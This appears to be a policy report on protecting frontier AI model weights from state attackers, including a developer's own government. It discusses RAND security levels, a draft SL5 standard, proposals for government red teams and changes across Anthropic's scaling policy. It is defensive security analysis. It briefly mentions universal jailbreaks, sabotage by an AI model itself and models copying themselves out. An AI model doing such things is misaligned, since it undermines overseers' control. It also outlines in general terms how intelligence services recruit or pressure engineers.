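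A home intelligence service has less drastic options. It can appeal to an engineer's patriotism, or put pressure on an engineer who needs a work visa to stay in the country. Threatening the engineer's visa would probably be illegal in a democracy, but the engineer may not want to risk losing it. Reporting the approach is also harder. An engineer can report a suspected foreign spy to the home country's counter-intelligence service, but that is little use if the same service made the approach.

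An allied intelligence service can appeal to shared interests when approaching an employee, or choose an employee who also holds its country's citizenship. It would have to hide the approach from the company and the home government, unless the home government had agreed to it. If the approach failed, its officers might have to leave the country, whereas the home government's officers would face at most an internal inquiry or a court case.

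Staff may also be wrong about who is approaching them. RAND notes that recruiters can easily pretend to work for someone else and choose a story that suits the target's beliefs. A foreign officer could therefore pose as an American one and might persuade an engineer who would refuse to help a foreign government.

RAND notes that governments may legally require suppliers to help them or have secret agreements with them. A foreign intelligence service without such power might have to break into the supplier or buy it, as the CIA and German intelligence bought Crypto AG. In its own country, an intelligence service can give a cloud company a legal order, and the developer using that company may never hear about it.

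In 2024, Congress widened the definition of the companies that Section 702 could compel. Critics argued that it might now cover coffee shops and landlords. According to the news site CyberScoop, the change was reportedly aimed at data centres, though the government never formally disclosed this. AI developers train and run their models in data centres, so a definition that covers them could affect those developers even if the change had nothing to do with AI.

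The supplier's location can matter more than the developer's. If an AI developer in Paris rents computers from an American cloud provider, American intelligence services belong to an ally of France but have the same powers over the provider as they have over other companies at home. The main deterrent to using those powers is then the risk that foreign customers may leave a supplier they no longer trust.

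**Physical entry.** RAND points out that courts often punish physical crimes more heavily than digital ones, which adds to the risk for foreign agents. An armed break-in also requires so much training and equipment that investigators can more easily trace it to the state behind it. Police with a warrant avoid these risks and don't need a cover story. The company will notice an open search, but its alarms and cameras won't stop it.

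An ally trying to get into a building in California is in much the same position as any other foreign government unless the American government helps it. But if the developer keeps a copy of its weights in a British data centre, the British police can use their domestic powers there, and American officers would need British cooperation. A company that keeps copies of its weights in several countries therefore increases the number of governments that could lawfully enter a building and seize a copy.

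A home intelligence service can get intercepted communications from phone and internet companies under its jurisdiction, while a foreign service must find another way to reach them. The developer is unlikely to notice interception by either service. An ally may already collect international traffic, as its own laws allow, and could share what it finds with the home service.

Domestic law can also protect a developer. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act did not let the government target US persons, which under the Act include American companies. To target a company in California under the Act's ordinary procedure, officials must submit a sworn application and show the court probable cause to believe the company is a foreign power or an agent of one. The court hears only the government's side, but a company that merely builds a powerful model shouldn't meet that test. Non-American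 staff of a French developer had less protection while outside the United States, because Section 702 let the government target them without individual court orders.

American legal limits don't bind a British intelligence service, so it might have more legal freedom than American services to intercept a Californian company's messages. The limits on American services can also change. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, two Senate committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

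## How the highest security level relies on government

SL5 is meant to withstand even a developer's own government, but Nevo and colleagues expected that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft standard that covers training and research as well as running finished models. It shows which parts of SL5 a company could build alone and which would involve the government.

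### The draft standard and its adversary

The six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025, and are on the team list in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). Philip Reiner, one of the six, runs IST, a US think tank. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

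The Task Force has a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data-centre operators. A second group, which includes national security leaders and government representatives, gave strategic direction. The people thanked by name include the deputy security chief of Anthropic, the security chief of OpenAI and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. Being thanked doesn't mean that they endorse everything in the draft.

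Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. It is a set of additions to NIST's standard catalogue of security controls, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what SL5 adds.

Thiergart and colleagues adopt RAND's description of the OC5 adversary and name no country. They write that "nation-state adversaries" have strong reasons to acquire models that can automate AI research, or to keep rivals from having them. They don't repeat RAND's warning about developers whose own country's intelligence services operate at home. Their list of attack routes covers insiders, suppliers, physical intrusion, networks, side channels (leaks such as stray radio signals) and malicious inputs to a model, but not legal orders.

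In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft came out, Thiergart (2025) said the Task Force aimed to give US AI companies the option of SL5. She spoke mostly about China, but added that other "highly cyber-powerful nations" might also have reasons to attack. She didn't name them, so they could include an ally. She discussed the United States only as the country to protect and as a partner in protecting it.

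### Controls that work against anyone

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. It contains smaller zones called weight enclaves, which hold the models and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Engineers can't write and run code interactively there.

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave per second, even if nobody notices a theft. This slows theft without blocking normal use because a model is far larger than the answers it produces. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify an exact limit, but at 100 kilobits a second, for example, the enclave could still send out about 2,000 words of plain text every second, while a one-terabyte model would take about two and a half years to leak.

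Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be from the most heavily vetted group of staff. Two authorised people must also be present whenever anyone is in the secure area. So an intelligence service that recruits one engineer still has to recruit or deceive a second person.

These controls hinder thieves of any nationality but do little if the company's managers comply with an order. The managers could instruct two approved employees to copy the weights onto an encrypted drive, which is how the draft already expects companies to move models between sites.

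The chips must refuse any firmware (their built-in control software) that the manufacturer hasn't signed, which protects them from an intruder who controls the computer around them. Every customer then depends on the manufacturer's signing key, and a government with legal power over the manufacturer might try to make it sign firmware. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can alter a chip during manufacture can get around every other protection, but they don't discuss a manufacturer acting under a government order.

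### Controls that rest on government specifications

The table sorts the main controls by the part that government plays in them.

| Control | What the developer must do | Government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Keep the SL5 network off all outside networks | None |
| Outbound limit | Cap the data leaving each weight enclave | None |
| Two-person rule | Require two approvals for sensitive operations | None |
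| Secure rooms | Build to suitable parts of ICD 705, the US standard for rooms holding the most sensitive intelligence | The Office of the Director of National Intelligence writes the standard |
| Shielded racks | Block radio leaks from machines that process the weights | The NSA writes the specification |
| Encryption between sites | Install two devices in a row from different suppliers | NIST writes the standard they must meet; the NSA certifies stronger ones |
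| Staff vetting | Sort staff into five levels and check them accordingly | Open |
| Trusted chip suppliers | Prefer approved makers for critical parts | Open: one useful programme is closed to companies without government contracts |

Using a government's specification doesn't necessarily give that government a way in. ICD 705 calls for continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows where safety codes allow, soundproofing and alarms. The NSA's specification for racks calls for shielding that cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion across a wide range of frequencies. A company can check these features itself. The American government wrote the rules for rooms that hold its own secrets, so it had good reason to make them work.

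Encryption is harder to check, because a published standard can hide a weakness, as people suspected of Dual_EC_DRBG. Thiergart and colleagues follow the NSA's "Rule of Two", which uses two devices so that the second should still protect the traffic if the first has a flaw. They count suppliers as different if they are different manufacturers, even if they come from the same country. Two American suppliers would therefore satisfy the rule, although one government could approach both. A flaw in a standard the devices share could also affect both of them.

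The rest of the design limits the damage if someone can read all the encrypted traffic. The outbound cap applies before any data reaches the link between sites, and the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves. They might learn a great deal about the company's research, but they couldn't extract a whole model quickly.

### Vetting, and who approves the building

Thiergart and colleagues are least sure about how to vet staff. They call their vetting system the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, but leave open whether any private version is good enough. Companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new laws to get adequate checks. The draft also suggests that, if the government cooperates, companies may want NSA-certified encryption devices, which only the government and its contractors can get.

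Even so, the draft gives the government a less direct role than its sources do. The company's chief security officer or the site's security manager approves the secure rooms, and the company issues its own clearances. Staff fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the application form for US government clearances, and the company checks it against sources that private firms can lawfully use. Employees in the two highest groups also have interviews, as do their referees. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

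A developer could therefore follow version 0.1 without letting an official inspect its building or giving an agency its staff files. That would be useful to a company worried about its own government, but Thiergart gave other reasons in her talk. She said that US clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many technical staff aren't US citizens, and that the strict separation of information usual in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. The draft leaves open whether a company's approval of its own rooms gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval, so a later version could drop the arrangement without contradicting this one.

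The vetting rules also show that the authors had foreign governments in mind. From the third of the five levels upwards, staff must report foreign contacts. An engineer in San Francisco would have to report meeting a British intelligence officer but not an FBI officer, although the limits on second jobs at that level might cover a paid arrangement with the FBI.

### What other proposals ask of government

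Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) propose much closer contact between government and AI developers in the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and compared four ways to improve security, from voluntary cooperation to binding law. Under the voluntary option, the NSA and the US civilian cyber-defence agency, CISA, would send red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Under the strictest option, developers of the highest-risk models would have to undergo government testing, and a regulator would receive the results.

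They favor government red teams for practical reasons. Some of these teams use classified intelligence to imitate Chinese and Russian operations. Government teams can also run much longer tests. CISA once spent eight months testing a federal agency, whereas commercial tests typically last two or three months, judging by the providers' websites.

Mitch and colleagues also offer three ways for government to check staff. It could give full clearances to people in sensitive jobs, though only US citizens would qualify. It could investigate people without clearing them and let the company decide what to do with the findings. Or the company could submit names and get back a pass or fail for each. They note that a similar programme for chemical plants found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

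These checks are designed to find ties to foreign intelligence agencies, not people who secretly work for the government running the checks. If the agency doing the vetting had a source inside the company, it would have a strong reason to let that person pass. The company would find this hard to detect if it received only a pass-or-fail answer, because it wouldn't see the evidence.

In their chapter on cooperation, Mitch and colleagues consider why a company might refuse a government red team. It might worry about its intellectual property, its duties to protect data, disruption to its work, or new scrutiny once officials have seen its weaknesses. They don't mention that the agency might later use what it learned to break in. They suggest agreeing on limits in advance and starting with a "purple team", in which the company's defenders watch the testers work. They offer this as a way to build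 trust, but it would also make it harder for the testers to leave something behind in the company's systems.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) addresses secret changes to a model, such as training it to serve an attacker. It proposes that teams from the US intelligence community try to break into companies' training data, computing clusters and development systems. Private security firms would separately try to corrupt models on test equipment. The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts or a critical-infrastructure designation. The results would be classified, but participating companies would share anonymised lessons.

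Banerjee and Aarne describe nation-state attackers as seeking to "undermine US AI capabilities" and as facing diplomatic costs if caught. An ally's intelligence service could fit parts of this description, but the wording effectively rules out the American government. When discussing political bias, however, they want independent oversight to keep the AI that government buys free from "both foreign influence and domestic capture". They also warn that government assessments of bias could easily become politicised, but they don't extend that caution to the intelligence teams that would test the companies' networks.

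*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 study, goes further than either proposal. Under his plan, the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command (the military's cyber force) would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. Some tests would start with an insider's login. He thinks a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely to exist without government support. His full-scale version would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the government would own the buildings and run them in partnership with companies.

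### The circularity objection

To reach SL5, a Californian developer might let US government agencies test its defences, vet its staff and perhaps own its data centre. The agencies would learn where the defences are weak and who has access to the weights. The developer could not then credibly claim that its defences would stop those agencies.

The proposals come close to stating this objection. A summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that government involvement is probably necessary because of the government's expertise but "carries its own risks".

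The seriousness of the problem depends on the kind of help the government provides. A company can use a published building standard without the government learning anything about it, and a briefing on Chinese hacking methods reveals little about the company that receives it. But background checks on staff give an agency personal information that it could use to pressure someone, and a government that owns the building controls who can enter it.

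Red teams also have a conflict of interest. Suppose the NSA breaks into an AI developer's network through an undisclosed flaw in a widely used program. If it explains how, the developer can protect itself, but the software's maker may learn of the flaw and fix it for everyone, including the NSA's foreign targets. The agency could avoid that by reporting the break-in but keeping the method vague. Nevo would require developers to fix critical findings quickly, but that wouldn't help with flaws the agency doesn't disclose to them.

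The usual argument for relying on government is that no one else has the expertise. Nevo argues that commercial testers can't replicate some of the techniques states use, and Banerjee and Aarne write that most companies lack the specialised skills to defend against intelligence services. Thiergart distinguishes SL5 from lower levels because it requires industry and government to work together. A developer that refused help would remain exposed to foreign services, and probably to its own government, since both could exploit the same unfixed flaws. Each flaw that a red team reports and the company fixes makes attacks harder for all of them.

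This is a good reason to accept help, especially for a developer that worries most about foreign theft. But it doesn't answer the objection, because the helping agency still knows more about the defences than any other attacker. Nevo's proposal avoids the contradiction because it aims only to protect American AI from foreign adversaries, with the government as a partner. The problem arises when a company uses the same measures to claim protection from every state at the OC5 level.

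A developer can get some of the expertise without using a serving intelligence officer. Former officials such as Joyce know how state operations work, though their knowledge goes out of date and they can't share current secrets. CISA's main job is defence, so it has less reason than the NSA or the CIA to keep a flaw secret for later use. But it is still part of the same government, and Mitch and colleagues report that it lost red-team staff in early 2025.

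For a developer in Paris, much of this help would come from an ally. The draft's building standards, encryption rules and preferred devices are American, and so are the agencies in all three proposals. The company could ask French agencies to do the testing and vetting instead, but then its home state would learn its weaknesses. If it used agencies from both countries, two friendly governments would know them.

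## Which state attackers developers' own frameworks cover

Anthropic's safety policy describes attackers by their resources and by the harm they could do with a stolen model, without naming any country. The company's current security standard explicitly excludes any state, friendly or hostile, that singles out the company as a target. For more powerful models, Anthropic recommends security close to SL4, but it would exempt attackers bound by a credible safety regime. It is unclear whether an intelligence service could qualify for that exemption.

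Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, many modelled on Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. Other companies' frameworks could therefore share any gap in Anthropic's description of attackers.

### The attackers that ASL-3 covers

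Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When a model's abilities cross a threshold, the company must apply the next level. A model crosses one ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ASL-3 security safeguards are meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

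Anthropic spelled out which attackers it meant:

| | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| States | Programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques" | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new kinds of attack or through an insider |
| Other outsiders | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks on undisclosed software flaws |
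| Insiders | Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and state-compromised insiders |

Anthropic left out the more capable outsiders because it expected testing to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model whose main danger is that it could help a science graduate. That reasoning applies to Britain as much as to Russia, so ASL-3's stated exclusion covers friendly states as well as rivals.

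The reason covers only some of the ways a state might use the weights, and hacking isn't one of them. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and perhaps stronger safeguards, but hadn't set a threshold for them.

The distinction between targeted and untargeted programmes also has an odd result. If an intelligence service collected internet traffic in bulk and happened to pick up an Anthropic password, ASL-3 would cover the attack, whichever country the service belonged to. If the same service then tried to use the password to get the weights, it would be targeting the company, and ASL-3 would no longer cover it. The standard doesn't list lawful demands as either in or out of scope, but its definition excludes them because it concerns "stealing", and handing over weights under a court order isn't theft.

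ASL-3 is also easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates. ASL-3 leaves out the insiders best placed to take the weights.

### The May 2025 change on insiders

Before 14 May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, and "sophisticated" insiders as well. In its public version history, Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

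That footnote defines a "sophisticated" insider by access, not skill, as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. The accountant is therefore in scope but the engineer who works with the weights every day is not, even though an intelligence service would rather recruit the engineer.

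Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two thresholds that called for ASL-3 security. For the weapons threshold, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than from theft, and that the few employees capable of theft didn't change the risk much. For the other threshold, a model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, it worried mainly about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

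The argument about weapons is reasonable if the thief is a careful intelligence service, because an engineer who passes the weights to one government hasn't given them to thousands of amateurs. But the argument depends on that government keeping its copy safe, and the Vault 7 leak showed that even the CIA can lose control of material about its own hacking tools.

Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect as a precaution when it launched Claude Opus 4 the same month, before it had decided whether the model needed that level of protection. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "nation-state attackers" as out of scope without specifying that they must be targeting the company, but it keeps "undifferentiated attacks from state-sponsored groups" in scope.

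The company planned for six routes of attack: employees' devices, suppliers, physical attacks, cloud systems, the misuse of limited access to gain more, and the removal of data. The physical route includes coercing employees, and the supplier route includes attacks on cloud providers. Neither includes a government serving an order on the company or its cloud provider.

ASL-3's defences would still hinder attackers who are out of scope, such as a friendly intelligence service, though Anthropic did not claim they would be enough to stop one. The company introduced more than 100 new controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 also included fake weights as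 bait for intruders and regular sweeps of its premises for listening devices.

### How SL4 became a recommendation

Version 2.2 also mentioned a future ASL-4 security standard that "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". "State-level" describes an attacker's ability, so the phrase could cover the US government as easily as the Chinese government. Anthropic never settled whether it covered both because, as Williams and Freund point out, it never clearly defined ASL-4.

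In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. It argued that the risk from AI depends on what all the leading developers do, and that if one company paused to build stronger defences while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

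When Anthropic rewrote its framework, it moved security against capable states into the recommendations. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic has weakened its future security commitments without lowering any protection already in place. They also report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, doesn't think a standard like SL5 is currently possible.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the company still listed it as current on 2 December. It no longer contains the lists of attackers from version 2.2, although Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

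The policy also uses "threat model" differently from the security field. For Anthropic, threat models are the specific ways AI models might pose threats, such as helping someone build a weapon. The company promises to describe these in its regular Risk Reports, but that doesn't commit it to publishing a list of who might try to steal its models.

The recommended security becomes stronger as models become more capable. For a model that could help amateurs make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the concern is individuals and "relatively small teams", and security should protect against opportunistic theft. For a model that could help design new weapons of this kind, security should withstand well-resourced, well-staffed attackers, which Anthropic thinks would probably mean around SL4.

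The most demanding recommendation, on automated research and development, applies to AI systems that could take over or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI. A developer should be able to argue that no attackers, "including those backed by top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. Anthropic again expects this to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

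| Document | Words for the strongest attackers | RAND level | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2.2, ASL-3 (14 May 2025) | States that "specifically target us" are left out | None | Only those without access to the weights |
| Version 2.2, planned ASL-4 | "state-level adversaries" | None | Not defined |
| Version 3.4, company plan (8 July 2026) | "the world's best-resourced attackers" | None | Monitoring of staff and AI systems |
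| Version 3.4, industry recommendation | "top-tier states"; "strongest plausible threat actors" | Roughly SL4 | Everyone, up to the chief executive |

Neither the ASL-3 lists nor version 3.4 mentions the developer's own government or its allies as an attacker. "Top-tier states" would include the United States on any ordinary reading, and the sentence containing the phrase doesn't limit it to foreign states.

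But Anthropic cites RAND's SL4 without RAND's warning about intelligence services that operate at home. A company could reach SL4 and still fall short of the stated goal if the top-tier state attacker were its own government.

SL4 is arguably too low even for foreign states, because a model that can automate AI research would be an obvious target for the top-priority operations that RAND assigns to SL5. A comment on the essay *The Checklist: What Succeeding at AI Safety Will Involve* makes this objection to an earlier idea of ASL-4, under which Anthropic would stop all but the most sophisticated state attacks. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected that dramatically faster AI research might require stronger security than ASL-4.

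The treatment of insiders has changed most since ASL-3. The recommendation for automated research covers malicious employees "with maximal levels of access". It calls for controls that would prevent even the chief executive from getting around the company's rules on how people may use its models. Because it doesn't mention motives, it applies to an engineer working for the FBI as much as to one working for Russia. The controls could also slow down a chief executive who had agreed to quietly help a government. But if an order bound the company, managers could change the rules to comply with it.

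### The exemption for members of a safety regime

Anthropic would base the level of security on the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Those inside such a regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". The recommendation on new chemical and biological weapons has a similar condition, with "governance regime" instead of "safety regime".

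The policy doesn't explain the exemption, but its goal suggests a reason. Anthropic wants to prevent stolen weights from making a catastrophe more likely, and a theft adds less danger if the thief has to follow the same safety rules as the developer. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it excluded targeted state attacks from ASL-3. In both cases, what an attacker could do with the weights mattered more than whether the attacker would try to steal them.

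The exemption also has practical arguments in its favor. SL4 is expensive, and companies that trust each other's safety practices could spend the money elsewhere. The wording "would not need to" also means a cautious developer could keep defending itself against everyone, and commercial rivalry would give it a reason to.

#### Developers or states

Anthropic doesn't define the "actors" who can qualify. The phrase "each other's model weights" suggests organisations with weights of their own, mostly AI developers, and the regime Anthropic has in mind also governs developers. On that reading, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could all join a regime and stop planning for theft by one another, but the exemption wouldn't cover any intelligence service.

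But this reading makes the exemption almost pointless. ASL-3 already covers corporate espionage teams, and developers would need SL4 because of states, not rival companies. If joining a regime is supposed to reduce the security that developers need, at least some states must be able to join.

Suppose the United States, Britain and China agreed to a regime with inspections, and France refused. Under the wider reading, a Californian developer could stop treating the Chinese intelligence services as threats to its weights but would still have to consider the French ones. This definition of a state attacker is unusual because it depends on whether a country takes part in the regime, regardless of whether that country is an ally or a rival.

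The home state's position is less clear. A government that enforces safety rules on companies isn't necessarily subject to them, so on a literal reading it is still "not bound". On that reading, a Californian developer would have to base its defences on the capabilities of the NSA, because the US government would be among the strongest attackers in the world.

Anthropic probably didn't intend that result, and developers can avoid it because of the word "plausible". A developer that finds it implausible that its own government would steal its weights can leave that government out of the calculation without saying so or explaining why, while a developer that finds it plausible would include it.

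#### Who decides that a regime is credible

Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. This could happen through national regulation, with different countries trying to harmonise their rules. In the meantime, auditors or standards bodies might do the job on a voluntary basis. The policy doesn't assign anyone to judge whether the regime itself is credible.

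By default, that judgement would fall to the developer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether its assessment of risk is adequate. In some cases outside experts must also review the report. Anthropic's rules bar these experts from having financial interests in the company or close personal ties to its staff, but don't mention ties to a government.

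*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on thezvi, objects that a company which judges the strength of its own arguments can always persuade itself. It also argues that a government with a veto over new models could use it as leverage over the companies, and that no process yet exists that everyone could trust. Deciding whether a regime is credible raises the same difficulty. Developers have an incentive to find it credible because that saves them money on security, while a government may be ruling on whether companies need to protect themselves from its own agencies.

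Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that new legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when developers should pause training (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Although the proposal concerns pauses rather than theft, it would give the home government a central part in running the safety regime.

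#### Intelligence services of participating countries

Under Anthropic's wording, an intelligence service could count either as part of the state that joined or as a separate body that the regime doesn't cover.

The likely reason for the exemption is weak when access is covert. A service that has secretly copied a model has to hide the copy from the developer and would presumably hide it from inspectors too, so nobody could check whether the service was following the safety rules. The exemption would make sense only if inspectors had access to classified computer systems in every participating country, including their own.

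A government that obtained the weights openly would be a better fit. If a defence ministry received a copy under a contract or a lawful demand, a regulator could in principle inspect how the ministry used it. But the developer would have handed over the weights itself, so SL4 would have been irrelevant.

The exemption currently applies to no state. Anthropic describes the regime as something it hopes to bring about, and Williams and Freund quote Karnofsky as saying that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". Every plausible state attacker therefore still counts, including friendly states.

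### After the November 2026 announcement

The recommendation on automated research now applies to Anthropic. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

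A company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and that progress seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so models advance by a factor of nine. At double the rate, they would advance by a factor of nine twice in one year, or 81 in total.

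METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already, though it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted report.

By its own account, Anthropic has reached the point at which it thinks a developer should have security around SL4, but it hasn't promised to have it. Anthropic lists two situations in which it would delay development until it met a higher standard. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build a comparable model, it would follow its own industry-wide recommendations. If all the competitors at this level had strong safety measures, it would match or exceed them. As thezvi points out, the list leaves out the most likely case, in which Anthropic has a close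 competitor with weaker safety measures.

The company does promise research and monitoring at this threshold. It plans ambitious security projects aimed at "the world's best-resourced attackers". It also wants to record all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. These records could help expose an engineer working for any government, including the company's own.

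Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists the company's safety goals, describes the progress of this work up to 19 October. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security, mostly to find out how much the restrictions would slow people down. It had not concentrated on the physical protection such a system would need, but it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. A broader effort to strengthen its security has a target date of July 2027, about eight months after the announcement.

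The roadmap doesn't name any friendly government as a threat. It sorts countries only in a passage on policy, which says Anthropic wants safety rules that don't slow AI development in democracies relative to autocracies. That puts the American government on the side to be protected, but the passage isn't about who might steal the weights. Anthropic redacts the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers, so its internal plans may cover attackers that the public version doesn't mention.

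Theft by a friendly government could also fall outside Anthropic's proposed legal definition of a safety incident. A policy proposal that Anthropic (2026) published in June defines a "critical safety incident" to include the "unauthorized exfiltration" of a model's weights, but doesn't specify whose authorisation counts. If a court orders a company to hand over its weights, the transfer is authorised by law even if the company objects. If an intelligence service secretly copies them under a classified legal authority, the government has authorised the act but the company has not.

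### What evaluations of other frameworks measure

The most detailed comparison of developers' frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the group's best practices would have scored 54 per cent. These scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

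Security against theft falls under risk treatment, where the median was 21 per cent. Stelling and colleagues use the term containment measures for information security that prevents people from stealing a model or the model from copying itself out. They want companies to specify these measures in advance and set a measurable standard for how well they must work. To do that for theft, a company must decide which thieves it means. Someone could test, at least roughly, whether a model is "highly protected against non-state attackers", but not whether it has "appropriate security".

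Some of their findings affect how much anyone can learn from a framework about the attackers it covers. Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks they hadn't identified. That criterion concerns dangers from the models themselves, but a company with no process for finding new dangers may have none for finding new attackers either. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to tell whether they kept their commitments.

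The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They recommend change logs, so that outsiders can tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. Anthropic's May 2025 change on insiders does well by that measure, because the company recorded what it had changed and why.

A framework can score highly without covering friendly governments, because the assessment measures whether commitments are present, not how good they are. Anthropic came first with a policy that explicitly excluded every state that targeted it. The overall scores also don't show which attackers the other 11 companies had in mind, so they don't establish that Anthropic's silence about its own government is typical of the industry.

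A company that borrowed Anthropic's wording would also end up with a different list of states. For Cohere, a Canadian company, "top-tier states" would most naturally refer to the United States, an ally. Canada's own intelligence services might not qualify, even though they have legal powers over Cohere that the NSA lacks.

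## How government guidance and law name the attacker

Most government texts on AI security describe attackers in words that could apply to anyone, such as "malicious cyber actors" or "external parties". Friendly governments don't appear among the attackers. California's law mentions the US government only to exclude its lawful activity. The US government also keeps lists of foreign adversaries for other purposes, and a developer that used one as its threat model would leave out every ally.

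The table compares guidance from security agencies, two codes of practice, two state laws, a White House plan, the main US adversary list and a Chinese framework.

| Text | Date | Legal force | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK-led guidelines for secure AI development | November 2023 | Advisory | "Attackers" of varying sophistication |
| NSA-led guidance on deploying AI | April 2024 | Advisory | "Malicious cyber actors" |
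| UK code of practice on AI cyber security | January 2025 | Voluntary | Left to each organisation's threat analysis |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Voluntary, but supports a binding law | Chosen by the developer, above a minimum |
| White House AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Policy | Malicious cyber actors and insiders |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Law | "Internal or external parties" |
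| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Law | Sophisticated actors, in the version legislators first passed |
| US list of foreign adversaries | January 2021, amended December 2024 | Binding, for technology transactions | Five countries and one politician |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Guidance | Thieves unnamed |

### Guidance from security agencies

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US agency CISA led work on the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, the oldest of the AI guidance documents. CISA (2023) counted 23 organisations behind the guidelines. They come from 18 countries and include France's cyber-security agency, Israel's cyber directorate and South Korea's intelligence service. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and RAND contributed.

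The guidelines warn that attackers could copy a model by acquiring its weights or reconstruct what it does by sending it queries. They contain no grades like RAND's and don't single out states. The NCSC advises each organisation to read the guidelines alongside its own "threat profile", because the sophistication and methods of an attack depend on the adversary. Nothing in the guidelines would prompt a developer to include its own government in that profile. The guidelines are advisory. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) still had them on its website in April 2026.

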